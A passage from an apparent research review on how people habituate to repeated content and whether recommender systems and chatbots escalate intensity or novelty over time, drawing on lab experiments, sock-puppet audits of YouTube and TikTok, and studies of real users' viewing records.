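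The startle reflex is limited evidence about pleasure. Startle is a defensive reaction to something unpleasant, and its main circuit lies in the lower part of the brain, at or below the pons. It doesn't depend on what a sound means, whereas a compliment pleases people partly because of what it says and whether they believe it. Experimenters can also raise the volume of a sound in equal steps of decibels, but flattery has no such scale, so it is hard to say whether going from "excellent" to "brilliant" is a small step or a large one. And if gradual increases affect blinking and sweating differently, there is little reason to assume that enjoyment will follow either of them.

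Strong stimuli do have one clear advantage, because habituation to them is generally slower than to weak ones. A system could therefore start with strong material to hold users' interest longer, but this doesn't justify increasing the intensity over time.

Enjoyment can also grow with repetition, and Galak and colleagues also call this "sensitization". They cite an experiment by Kahneman and Snell in which people came to like a favourite song less but an initially unpleasant yogurt more. The yogurt result may instead show that people habituated to a taste they disliked.

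Kim's experiments come closer to measuring how escalation affects enjoyment, although they vary quantity instead of intensity. In five experiments and a study of archival data, Kim compared growing and shrinking sequences with the same total, such as songs of three, four and five minutes or the same lengths in reverse. Enjoyment fell faster when the portions grew, because each one seemed large next to the one before and people felt they had consumed more. The effect weakened when people had an outside standard for judging the quantity.

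Kim's experiments complicate the advice from the service models, which often favour a rising sequence because customers enjoy an activity that exceeds their expectations. In the experiments, people felt they had had too much when a portion was larger than the previous one. A chatbot that escalates by writing longer and warmer replies increases both quantity and intensity, so it could produce either effect.

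### Supplying something new

Galak and colleagues tested whether variety helps more than repeating a favourite, and whether the answer depends on the pace. They asked 106 members of an online panel to choose their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some people then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a shuffled playlist of all three, also for nine plays. Within each group, some heard the songs back to back and others waited a minute between them. At the end, everyone rated the whole experience from 1 to 9:

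| Pace | Favourite song only | Three-song playlist |
|---|---|---|
| Back to back | 4.65 | 7.44 |
| One-minute gaps | 6.21 | 4.33 |

Without gaps, variety scored nearly three points higher than the favourite, even though people liked two of the three songs slightly less. With gaps, the favourite scored almost two points higher. The interaction between variety and pace was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.32, accounting for about a third of the variation that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. The favourite did better with gaps because enjoyment of it, as rated during the session, fell substantially when the plays ran together but not significantly when a minute separated them.

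Rest therefore maintained much of the enjoyment that would otherwise have required novelty. But the playlist without gaps has the highest rating in the table, and people in the gap conditions enjoyed themselves less overall. This may be partly because some of them spent each gap watching a progress bar and others solved anagrams. A system rewarded for enjoyment within a session would choose continuous variety over a favourite with breaks, especially if it were also rewarded for keeping the user busy.

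People tend to overestimate how much variety they will want. In another experiment, Galak and colleagues had 70 students make a ten-piece playlist from nine classical recordings. When there were two-minute gaps between pieces, students who chose everything in advance picked 7.25 different recordings on average, compared with 5.77 for those who chose one at a time. Those who chose in advance also enjoyed the music less, with a mean rating of 0.06 against 1.71 on a scale from −4 to 4. Without gaps, the two groups did not differ significantly in variety or enjoyment.

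A similar experiment used beach photographs, with 138 usable participants and gaps of 0, 30, 60 and 90 seconds. People who chose as they went along picked fewer different photographs as the gaps grew, from an average of 10 to 8.4, while people who chose in advance did not. The difference in how the two groups responded to the gaps was only marginally significant for variety (p = 0.098), but it was significant for enjoyment. A company that asks users how much variety they want may therefore supply more than they will enjoy, particularly if those users return at intervals.

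The order of varied items also matters. In the rebounding bandit model, alternating two equally good songs (A, B, A, B) scores 11.5, while grouping them (A, A, B, B) scores 11. But *Better Together* (Chen and Redden, 2024) found the opposite pattern in six studies with snacks, TikTok videos, drawings, nature photographs, art and music. Enjoyment fell more slowly when items of the same type were grouped together than when the types were mixed.

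This is consistent with the finding that a playlist can beat a single song, because Galak and colleagues compared different amounts of variety, while Chen and Redden compared different arrangements of it. Chen and Redden attribute the benefit of clustering to attention, since someone who stays with one kind of thing notices more of the subtle differences within it. The advantage disappeared when regular distractions interrupted people or when the stimuli had few details to discover. Prompting people to look for details could also offset the advantage.

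Helping users notice more is therefore an alternative to both novelty and escalation. It would suit a recommender showing ten sailing videos better than a chatbot repeating "excellent question", because there is little to discover in that phrase. A chatbot that explained what was good about a particular paragraph would give the user something new to notice without making the praise stronger.

Constant switching can make people more bored. Tam and Inzlicht (2024) report seven experiments with 1,223 people in total in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*. They first gave 140 American adults ten minutes with a set of interesting videos and ten minutes with a set of boring ones. The median number of skips to another video was four in the interesting set and eight in the boring set. A platform that counted how many videos people opened would have scored the boring set higher.

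When Tam and Inzlicht asked 231 students to compare watching videos with and without the option to switch, 81% preferred to have the option, and on average the students predicted that it would make them less bored. In one experiment, 159 other students spent ten minutes with a single video and ten minutes with seven shorter ones that they could skip between. They were more bored when they could switch, rating their boredom at 3.72 out of 7, compared with 3.26 for the single video. They were also less satisfied. The difference in boredom was a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.25), which is small by convention. An experiment in which 166 students could skip around within a long video gave nearly the same result (d = 0.23).

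For these experiments, Tam and Inzlicht chose videos that pilot viewers had found about equally boring. This isolates the effect of switching but removes the main reason to switch, to find something better. When 174 students used YouTube and chose their own videos, the difference in boredom shrank to d = 0.16, and satisfaction was nearly the same whether they stayed with one video (5.19) or watched as they usually would (5.17).

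The last two experiments used older and more varied samples, with 178 people reading articles and 175 watching videos. Neither found an overall difference in boredom. In both, people were more bored in whichever session came second, which may simply be because they got tired of taking part. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that a session of switching might instead make people expect more from the next thing they watch. In the final experiment, people who began by switching reported a stronger overall sense of missing out on other videos. If they are right, supplying novelty can raise the adaptation level and make a single ordinary video seem duller afterwards. But the order effects don't show which explanation is correct, and switching was at most mildly harmful in any of these experiments.

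### From minutes to weeks

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and their results favour novelty over escalation for a single sitting without breaks. Galak and colleagues showed directly that variety can keep enjoyment higher than repeating a favourite does. In the experiments on intensity, researchers didn't test whether escalation restores enjoyment, because they never gave people a stronger version of something pleasant after they had tired of it. The case for novelty is also limited, because clustering can work better than constant change, and short breaks can make a repeated favourite more enjoyable than a varied playlist.

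These results may not extend to someone who uses a chatbot every day for a month. A minute was enough to protect enjoyment of a song, but some pleasures fade even with much longer gaps, so a night's sleep may not be enough to protect enjoyment of a compliment. Galak and colleagues cite an experiment by Zandstra, de Graaf and van Trijp in which Dutch participants ate the same pasta with curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and showed considerable satiation.

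Two general properties of habituation suggest that daily use could differ from a single long session. Habituation usually develops more slowly when exposures are widely spaced, but it then lasts longer. And when a response repeatedly habituates and recovers, it habituates faster each time. A chatbot's compliments might therefore please a user again every morning in the first week, but lose their effect earlier in the day by the fourth week. Trials that follow chatbot users for several weeks can test this.

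To compare novelty and escalation fairly, researchers would have to let people tire of one pleasant stimulus and then divide them into three groups. One group would get a stronger version, another would get something different but no stronger, and the third would get the original again after a rest. Repeating this over several weeks would show whether any renewed enjoyment lasts, and whether the group given the stronger version comes to need an even stronger one.

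## Audits of recommenders with simulated users

Laboratory experiments can show that people tire of a song, but finding out how a company's recommender responds requires observing it in operation over many sessions. Outside researchers usually do this with a sock puppet, an account that they or their software run to see what the platform serves. These audits mainly provide evidence on the second claim in the escalation argument, that the system gives a person newer or stronger material over time.

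### How a sock-puppet audit works

In most audits, the account first builds a history, for example by searching for flat-earth videos and watching 25 of them. Then it follows a rule, such as "play whatever comes next" or "finish anything about cooking and skip the rest", while the researchers record everything the platform offers. Afterwards they label the videos by topic, political slant or tone and check whether the mix has changed.

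*Empire Amplifier* (2026) used sock puppets to test whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian-language videos. It gives practical reasons for the method. Software can run the same test many times, and researchers don't have to collect anyone's private viewing data.

Researchers also use simulated users because a person's feed depends on both what the platform offers and what the person chooses, and each influences the other. When software makes the choices by a known rule, researchers know the user's half of that loop exactly. But the results depend on the rule. A platform may treat an account that finishes every political video quite differently from one that finishes half of them.

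### The dispute over YouTube's rabbit hole

Tufekci's 2018 New York Times essay drew on accounts of this kind, run by hand. To see whether only right-wing viewing led to extreme videos, Tufekci opened a new account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and then let the recommender choose. Tufekci wrote that it was soon recommending left-wing conspiracy videos. The essay, an opinion piece describing one writer's experience, framed the debate for years.

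Ribeiro and colleagues gave the idea academic support in 2020. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes their study as tracing YouTube's recommendations along a path from pseudo-intellectual channels to the alt-right. Later writers, including Tomkins, quote the line that users "consistently migrate from milder to more extreme content", but this migration doesn't show whether the recommender led them there. The recommendations in the study came from accounts with no viewing history, so they couldn't show what YouTube would offer someone partway along the path.

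In 2023, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, or simulated users, for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each puppet was assigned a political leaning, from very left to very right, and watched 100 videos with that leaning for 30 seconds each. It then started from one of those videos and played the next video YouTube queued, 20 times in a row. The researchers scored each video's slant from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), using the political accounts followed by people who had shared it on Twitter. They also counted recommendations from a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as "Conspiracy", "QAnon" and "Alt-right".

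Average slant hardly changed, going from 0.77 to 0.79 among the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched and from −0.75 to −0.79 among the very-left videos that very-left accounts watched. The share of recommendations from problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. It then fell, probably because the list covered fewer of the channels that appeared later. YouTube recommended the most of this material to very-right accounts. By the paper's counts, it made up about 1.4% of their recommendations, compared with 1.0% for centrist accounts.

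Haroon and colleagues also found the rise in accounts with moderate histories and in accounts trained on a balanced mix of very-left, centrist and very-right videos. Because accounts with such different histories all showed the same change, a learned personal taste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Much of the rise looks like a general pattern in what YouTube queued up after political videos. By the twentieth step, the very-right accounts were getting 37% more very-right videos than they started with. But the increase was largest at the first step, at 70%, which would be odd for a system that escalates as viewing continues.

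In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) asked what a person would have watched without the recommender. They took the 2021 and 2022 viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right material, and had four bots replay the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then continued with the person's own next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation, and one a random homepage recommendation.

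On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The recommendation paths did not become more or less extreme over the 60 videos. This evidence suggests that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderated what its most partisan viewers watched.

Both results can be true because Haroon and colleagues compared late recommendations with early ones, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a person's own choices. A recommender can add a few conspiracy channels as a viewer follows its recommendations and still suggest milder videos than the viewer would choose. The accounts also had very different watch histories, since 100 political videos of one leaning is a more uniform history than almost anyone has.

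Neither study can settle what Tufekci saw in 2018, because YouTube substantially changed its recommendations in 2019. The older work has also become harder to repeat because, according to *Rabble-Rousers*, YouTube no longer gives outside software the access that made such tracing possible.

### TikTok and YouTube Shorts

*Normalizing toxicity* (2025), the journal version of a 2024 report called *Safer Scrolling*, tested TikTok with four blank accounts in August and September 2023. Each account had a profile drawn from interviews with young people who had engaged with misogynistic content online. One profile centred on loneliness. A researcher used each account for an hour a day for seven days, playing videos to the end if they fitted the profile and never liking, commenting or searching. After five days, the share of misogynistic videos had risen from 13% to 56%.

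A TikTok spokesperson, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Social media algorithms 'amplifying misogynistic content'*, objected that the method "does not reflect how real people experience TikTok". The percentages have a more specific problem, because the researchers kept links only to the videos that fitted each profile and coded only those. The 56% therefore seems to be a share of the matching videos, not of the whole feed.

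The average also combines different trends. Over the week, misogynistic videos rose from 24% to 93% on the account with the most radical profile and from 16% to 60% on the loneliness account. On the other two accounts, openly misogynistic videos began to give way to softer material about masculinity and "how women think". The researchers regard this material as a sanitized version of the same thing, and they may be right, but the change isn't a rise in intensity.

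For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 64 accounts for 16 days in September 2025 and four more for ten days in January 2026, all through servers in the United States. The accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos. The topics were flat-earth belief, vaccination, climate change, US politics and, for comparison, cooking. A language model used each video's description and transcript to classify it as suited to the account or not. The accounts watched suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.

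Half of the September accounts began with both cooking and a polarising topic, and cooking came to dominate their feeds. The other 32 began with only a polarising topic, eight accounts per topic, but also watched any cooking videos that appeared. The politics accounts encountered 5,117 videos on their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccination accounts 126, and the climate accounts six. Politics soon made up 60–80% of the politics accounts' feeds and stayed near that level, while cooking eventually dominated the feeds of the other three groups.

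Pecher and colleagues call this takeover a neutralising effect. Some of it must be TikTok's response to the accounts bookmarking every recipe they saw. But the politics accounts also bookmarked every recipe they saw, and they kept getting politics. Popularity doesn't explain the difference well either, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and for US politics have similar numbers of uses. TikTok seems to treat misinformation-prone topics differently, by deliberate policy or for some other reason.

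The four January accounts watched both sides of US politics. Their feeds leaned towards videos critical of the right, and slightly more so by the end, which may only reflect the news that month.

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and a range of general subjects. They followed the recommendations 50 videos deep and collected 685,842 videos in all. The political subjects almost vanished at the first recommendation, and entertainment with a joyful or neutral tone replaced them. Watching each video for three seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute made no real difference to how fast the subject disappeared.

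The labels for tone are rough. GPT-4o assigned them from titles and transcripts, and it identified the right emotion only 61.5% of the time on one standard test set and 72.4% on another. A cheerful tone is also a poor guide to intensity, since a stunt video can be both joyful and extreme.

### Accounts that never get bored

These audits cover different platforms and years, and they measured different things. The last column of this table shows what their simulated users had in common.

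| Audit | Platform and date | What happened | How the account chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | YouTube, published 2023 | Problematic channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5%; slant barely changed | Always played the next video |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | YouTube, using histories from 2021–22 | Recommendations were less partisan than the person's own choices | Replayed a history, then followed a fixed rule |
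| *Normalizing toxicity* | TikTok, August–September 2023 | Misogynistic videos rose from 13% to 56% | Finished whatever fitted the profile |
| Cakmak and colleagues | YouTube Shorts, published 2025 | Politics gave way to entertainment at once | Watched every video for a set time |
| Pecher and colleagues | TikTok, September 2025 and January 2026 | US politics stayed high; misinformation topics faded | Finished, liked and bookmarked whatever fitted |

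None of these audits made the account's response to a new video depend on how many similar ones it had already played. A scripted account responds to the fortieth angry monologue the same way it did to the first, so the platform has no declining response to react to. If the feed still changes, the system must be learning the account's taste or following a pattern that it applies to everyone.

The *Normalizing toxicity* result looks like the first of these. A researcher finished every video that suited a lonely or resentful young man, and TikTok supplied more like them. Pecher and colleagues' politics feeds followed the same course, rising quickly and then levelling off, as one would expect when a system learns a fixed taste. The Shorts result is a clear case of a general pattern, because every session began in a browser with no history and the change came before the system had much to learn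 from.

An audit with simulated users can't show that habituation drove the rise in misogynistic videos from 13% to 56% of the feed, because the result would have been the same if people didn't habituate. The rise is still a problem for teenagers, whatever caused it.

One young person interviewed in *Normalizing toxicity* described getting used to "shock factor" websites and then wondering "what's gonna shock me at this point?" This fits a raised adaptation level, which the rules for the four accounts could not produce.

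Making simulated users more lifelike doesn't by itself make them habituate. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, using a language model to decide what each account would like, follow or ignore. Each account had a persona with an age, a home city and political views. The researchers found that X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic and polarising posts than its chronological one. But their software sent each post to the model in a separate call with the same description of the persona, so the model would judge a post the same way on the last day as on the first. They also prompted the agent to do something active at least once every five posts, which kept it from going quiet as a bored person might.

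Fixed behaviour suited Morosini and colleagues, who wanted to know how X responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location. Changes in behaviour would have made the comparison less clear. But the same design can't answer questions about habituation.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' control bot is a partial exception, because it replays the viewing history of a real person, who could get bored. But any boredom is already reflected in that history, and the bot plays the next video on its list whatever YouTube recommends, so researchers can't observe how the recommender and the boredom would have affected each other.

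### Patterns learned from people who do get bored

A recommender might show a bot increasingly intense content even though the bot can't habituate. Suppose that people who have watched 30 mild boxing clips tend to skip the next mild one and finish a compilation of knockouts. A recommender trained on their records could learn to offer knockouts after about 30 mild clips. It would then offer them to a bot with that history, even though the bot would have kept watching mild clips indefinitely. The escalation would be real, and it would be caused by habituation in the people whose records trained the recommender.

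Companies can also write the expectation that users will get bored into the algorithm by hand. In 2021, Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* reported on an internal TikTok document that explains the algorithm to non-technical staff. Gizmodo says a company spokesperson confirmed the document was genuine. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, it warns that if the app keeps pushing one kind of video at a user, "he would quickly get bored and close the app". According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, one remedy the document suggests is to mark down categories the user has already watched that day, which would affect sock puppets as well as real users.

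YouTube's effort to widen users' tastes grew out of a similar concern. Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019) summarises reporting that the system did this by linking different kinds of video that appealed to the same audience. Hmm Daily points out that a system that ignores how extreme the videos are could use such a link to send viewers towards either more or less extreme videos.

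Pecher and colleagues may have observed a built-in push for variety. Towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of relevant videos in the politics feeds dropped to about 20% and then recovered, although the accounts had liked everything on their topic. A rule against repetition could cause such drops, but so could ordinary exploration, in which a recommender shows other subjects to check for interests it has missed. The audit provides no way to distinguish the two.

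The YouTube results show little sign of inherited escalation. If the recommender had learned that viewers of partisan videos need stronger ones over time, Haroon and colleagues' very-right accounts should have seen a clear rise in slant, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots should have drifted towards more extreme videos. Neither happened, though trails of 20 and 60 videos may be too short for such a pattern to appear.

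Another reason to be careful with these null results is that sock puppets might understate the escalation that easily bored people encounter. The lab work found that some people's enjoyment stays steady under repetition while other people's drops early. A sock puppet that finishes every video on a subject for two weeks resembles the first group. A recommender that adjusts to individuals might therefore class it as a viewer who doesn't need anything new, and change its recommendations less than it would for an ordinary viewer.

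Researchers could test whether a recommender has learned to respond to habituation by varying when bots watch. Two accounts with identical histories could watch the same 200 videos, one in a single evening and the other over a fortnight. People recover between sessions, so a recommender that has learned from users' habituation should offer the first account more varied or more intense videos. A difference between the accounts could also have another cause, because many recommenders give recent viewing more weight anyway. Haroon and colleagues say their audit was not designed to address what happens when a user stops watching and later returns.

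### An audit with a simulated user who habituates

The more direct approach is to make the bot's response fade with repetition, as several research simulators already do. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), settings control how far back a simulated user's memory goes, the threshold at which boredom starts, and the size of the boredom penalty. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024), a simulated user tires of a category once it accounts for five of their last ten clicks.

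In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated user against seven standard recommendation algorithms. The user has a cognitive reserve between 0 and 1, which rises when an item is attractive and falls when it is tiring. Similarity to earlier items is one of the things that make an item tiring. The researchers state that the user's inner states are constructs of the model and that nobody has checked them against measurements of real people.

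Simulations, unlike live audits, let researchers remove the recommender's need to learn users' tastes. In an extra test, Curmei and colleagues gave their simulated recommender perfect knowledge of the user's tastes at every step. The circling and oscillating preferences seen earlier mostly remained, so the recommender's mistaken guesses were not the main cause. But none of these simulations involves a live platform, and the boredom rules above concern categories and similar items. They give a system reason to change the subject, but include no separate variable for intensity.

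Two audits of live platforms have simulated users who lose interest. In one, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots with a far-right history switch abruptly to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120 videos rather than 30 before switching.

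In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) came closer to imitating boredom on TikTok's mobile app. They cloned an account by recording the messages the app sends to TikTok about what the user watched, then replaying them from new accounts. In a test with cooking videos, the clones' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. Researchers can therefore give several accounts the same viewing history and then have each behave differently.

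In a first experiment, cloned accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos over the next 200, while those that began skipping them got 16% and those that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%. TikTok thus showed less of the topic as interest faded. Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the design five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and had some of the accounts start watching again after skipping the topic for 200 videos. The topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the fitness runs and two of the betting runs. A viewer whose interest recovered after a break would see roughly the same thing.

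The audit measured only how much of a topic each account received. If TikTok had responded to the skipping with fewer but more extreme fitness videos, moving from stretching routines to crash diets, the counts would not have shown the escalation. The skipping was also all or nothing, whereas a person who is habituating doesn't reject a subject outright and may still finish a strong example of it.

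A better test would combine Kaplan and colleagues' clones with a rule for adaptation. Suppose, as an illustration, that human raters score videos from 0 to 10 for intensity. The bot has an adaptation level that starts at 0, moves a fifth of the way toward the intensity of each video it watches, and falls by a fifth each time it skips one. It watches a video only if the intensity is at least 1 above this level. If the platform serves only 4s, the bot watches seven, skips the eighth, and then skips about one in every three or four. It would watch a 5 at any point in this sequence, but after a few 5s it skips the next one or two 4s before watching another.

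A bot that gets bored with repeated content can trigger escalation in a way that a scripted bot never does. An account that finishes everything it is shown encourages preference amplification. Boredom has the opposite effect and is, in the terms of the 2022 paper *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a negative feedback loop. Researchers can see whether the platform responds to it with a new subject or a stronger version of the old one.

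The comparison needs other clones with the same history:

- One has a fixed taste and watches everything rated 4 or above.
- Another skips as often as the habituating bot and at the same positions in the feed, whatever is on the screen, in case the platform is simply reacting to skips.
- A third follows the habituating rule but takes a week off between sessions, during which its adaptation level returns to 0.

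If the habituating bot's feed becomes more intense while the feeds of the first two don't, the fading response is probably the cause. If so, the rested clone's feed should intensify more slowly or not at all. Kaplan and colleagues also found that they could fetch an account's next 200 videos without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them, so the researchers could measure intensity during the test without affecting the feed.

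The bot should also be able to leave. Pecher and colleagues' accounts stayed for about an hour a day and Kaplan and colleagues' for 200 videos at a time, regardless of what they were shown. In the simple model earlier, a threshold for leaving produced a steady climb, and users closing the app are a concern in TikTok's own document. An audit whose bots never leave because of what they are shown removes the signal most likely to cause escalation.

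Even a well-made audit with habituating accounts would show only how a platform treats accounts that habituate in the way the researchers chose. It would also miss escalation from one release of the recommender to the next, because a few hundred bots among a billion users won't change what the company builds. An account that never habituates is the right tool for detecting that escalation. If researchers run the same script on every new version and the feed keeps getting stronger, the account can't be the reason, although the supply of videos might be. Haroon and colleagues have built a site for roughly this purpose, which publishes YouTube's daily recommendations to left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning sock puppets.

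## Viewing records and platform experiments with real users

Records of real users can cover a part of the escalation argument that the sock-puppet audits left out, because scripted accounts don't get bored. But a viewing history mixes the effects of what the platform offered, what the person chose and what was in the news. Companies can separate these influences by randomly assigning what users receive. A few have published their results, mostly for adverts and notifications rather than videos.

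### A year of YouTube histories

For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and collected their YouTube histories for the year between. The surveys asked whether people would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their side of an issue, such as abortion or immigration. Each person answered about two issues on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used the score that rose more. They labelled people "more extreme" if that score rose by more than about 1.45 points, which was one standard deviation above the average. After excluding anyone who had watched fewer than 50 videos, this group had 52 people, compared with 286 whose views had stayed roughly the same.

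The researchers then scored the videos' titles and transcripts for anger, grievance and four other markers of extremist language. Over the whole year, the more extreme group's videos contained 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance than the comparison group's. But between the first and last quarters, the more extreme group's exposure to anger fell by 31% and its exposure to grievance by 20%, while in the comparison group anger rose by 11% and grievance by 1%. The exact size of the fall in anger is uncertain, because the quarterly changes in the paper compound to a fall closer to 27%.

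These records let us test the second step in the escalation argument, that a system gives the same person stronger material over time. If YouTube had been showing each viewer angrier videos as their response faded, we would most expect to see this among people whose views hardened. They did watch angrier videos than other people, but the videos they watched became less angry over the year.

One marker, language about out-groups, did rise steeply. Its quarterly changes compound to an increase of about 70% in the more extreme group and 30% in the comparison group. This could lend some support to the idea that escalation takes the form of "us and them" talk, although the more extreme group heard slightly less of this language than the comparison group over the full year.

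News events make all of these trends harder to interpret. Anger peaked around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a sharp rise in inflation. The comparison group's exposure to anger rose over the same year, so a generally calmer news year can't explain why the more extreme group's exposure fell. But the two groups may have followed different stories. If the more extreme group watched a lot about vaccine mandates in late 2021, for example, its exposure to anger could have fallen because that dispute cooled.

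The sample is also very small, at only 52 people. To stop heavy viewers from dominating, the researchers drew thousands of videos at random from the 52 viewing histories, giving each person equal weight, and ran their significance tests on the draws. Drawing more videos does not add more people, and even a change of 0.2% came out as significant, so the tests are a poor guide to whether another 52 people would show the same trend.

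The researchers selected the group using two surveys a year apart, which can't show when someone's views changed. One person's views might have hardened in September, during a spell of watching angry videos, before they moved on to calmer ones. Another person might have been watching stronger and stronger material for years and reached a peak before the first survey. Selecting people by the larger of two changes also brings in some who just happened to answer differently the second time.

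Given these weaknesses, the study is modest evidence against steady escalation in what people watch. It can't test the first or third link, because nobody showed the viewers an old video again to see whether their response had faded. The histories also don't include videos that YouTube offered but viewers ignored.

Chandio and Nithyanand also asked whether producers or viewers lead. They identified 34 channels that the more extreme group watched unusually heavily, most of them news channels, including CNN and MSNBC. Anger in these channels' output rose by about 36% from the first quarter to the last, if we compound the quarterly changes, while the group's overall viewing became less angry. This difference may be partly because people also watched music, cooking and other entertainment.

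To see whether production or viewing changed first, the researchers used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. In the more extreme group, the amount of anger, out-group language and language about power in new videos predicted what people watched three to five days later. Viewing predicted later production only for anger. The researchers conclude that producers mostly lead this group, with a feedback loop for anger. In the comparison group, viewing predicted production for two markers, and production didn't predict viewing for any.

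This is weak evidence about causes. Only six of the 24 tests were significant, and the paper reports each test at the time lag that gave the most favourable result, which makes chance findings more likely. The 52 viewers can't change what CNN broadcasts, so they would have to represent a much larger audience. Producers and viewers might also both be reacting to the news, with producers reacting faster. Even a real feedback loop could come from preference amplification rather than habituation.

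### Intensity, novelty and repetition in feeds

A platform can have a reason to serve intense material even if nobody habituates. In a note of 15 November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more, on average, with content that comes close to breaking the company's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He wrote that this applied to almost every category, including revealing photographs and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. The note appears in VWS (2020), an email that the Dutch health ministry released.

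This claim compares different posts at one moment rather than following one person over time, so it tests none of the three links. Engagement could rise towards the line in this way even if nobody tired of borderline posts. Zuckerberg's statement could explain why a system would start at a high intensity, like the greedy optimizer in the simple model, but not why it would keep escalating.

Zuckerberg also wrote that the pattern seemed to exist wherever Facebook drew the line. This could mean that people respond to how far a post departs from what they normally see, which would resemble an adaptation level. It could also mean that people are drawn to whatever is nearly forbidden, which wouldn't require them to have got used to anything. Facebook responded by distributing borderline posts less, so that its ranking system no longer rewarded people for approaching the line.

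The European Commission has criticised TikTok's feed on different grounds. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU urges TikTok to change 'addictive' design* (2026) quotes the Commission's argument that constantly "rewarding" users with new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling. This claim about novelty and wanting is relevant to the second link, but the Commission did not argue there that the new content has to get stronger, or that TikTok supplies it because users have tired of the old.

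In November the European Commission added a complaint about repetition. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns what the Commission calls the recommender's "rabbit hole effect". Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the Commission objects to the feed recommending more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. The Commission says this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Such a feed could harm someone even if the hundredth video were no more intense than the first. The mechanism is closer to preference amplification than to escalation.

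Both findings are preliminary. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February one "categorically false and entirely meritless" and could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November finding relies on TikTok's legal duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission could therefore win its case without showing that any user habituated.

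### Personalization and the limits of novelty

The Commission makes two contrasting complaints, one about endless new content and the other about more of the same. A large experiment on Spotify suggests that a recommender built to increase consumption may favour more of the same, at least at first.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week experiment in 17 countries in spring 2019, with 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the platform. Each user saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. For some users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their demographic details and the music they had listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

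Personalized recommendations increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. They also reduced the diversity of listening by 11.5% among people who played at least one podcast. The measure of diversity was Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of a person's listening falls in one category, such as comedy or true crime, and highest if it is spread evenly over all 13 categories.

The diversity figure is less certain than the streams figure because personalization also changed who played podcasts. The extra streams came from people who would otherwise have played none. Holtz and colleagues estimate that these people played about one and a half podcasts each, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer than before. Someone who plays only one or two podcasts can't listen to much variety, so some of the narrowing may be due to the added light listeners.

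The experiment is relevant to the second link but covers only the start of the process. Spotify chose the recommendations in advance, never updated them, and hid the shelf once a user had played or followed a podcast, so the system could not respond to boredom. It narrowed people's listening because their familiar tastes predict well what they will try first. A system might still recommend more novel content later, when people start to tire of what they usually like.

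Holtz and colleagues cite earlier Spotify research which found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service and more likely to start paying for it. That research was observational, and people who enjoy variety may differ in other ways. Still, a team rewarded for retention could have a reason to add variety that a team rewarded for streams does not have.

But adding novelty doesn't help indefinitely. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, look for the point at which it stops helping a user. They ran four recommendation methods on about a million film ratings and 19 million records of music listening. They compared how varied each list of recommendations was with how often it included the item the person chose next.

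On the music data, one personalized method did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. On the film data, variety had less effect, and adding more soon stopped helping. It tended to stop helping sooner for people with short histories.

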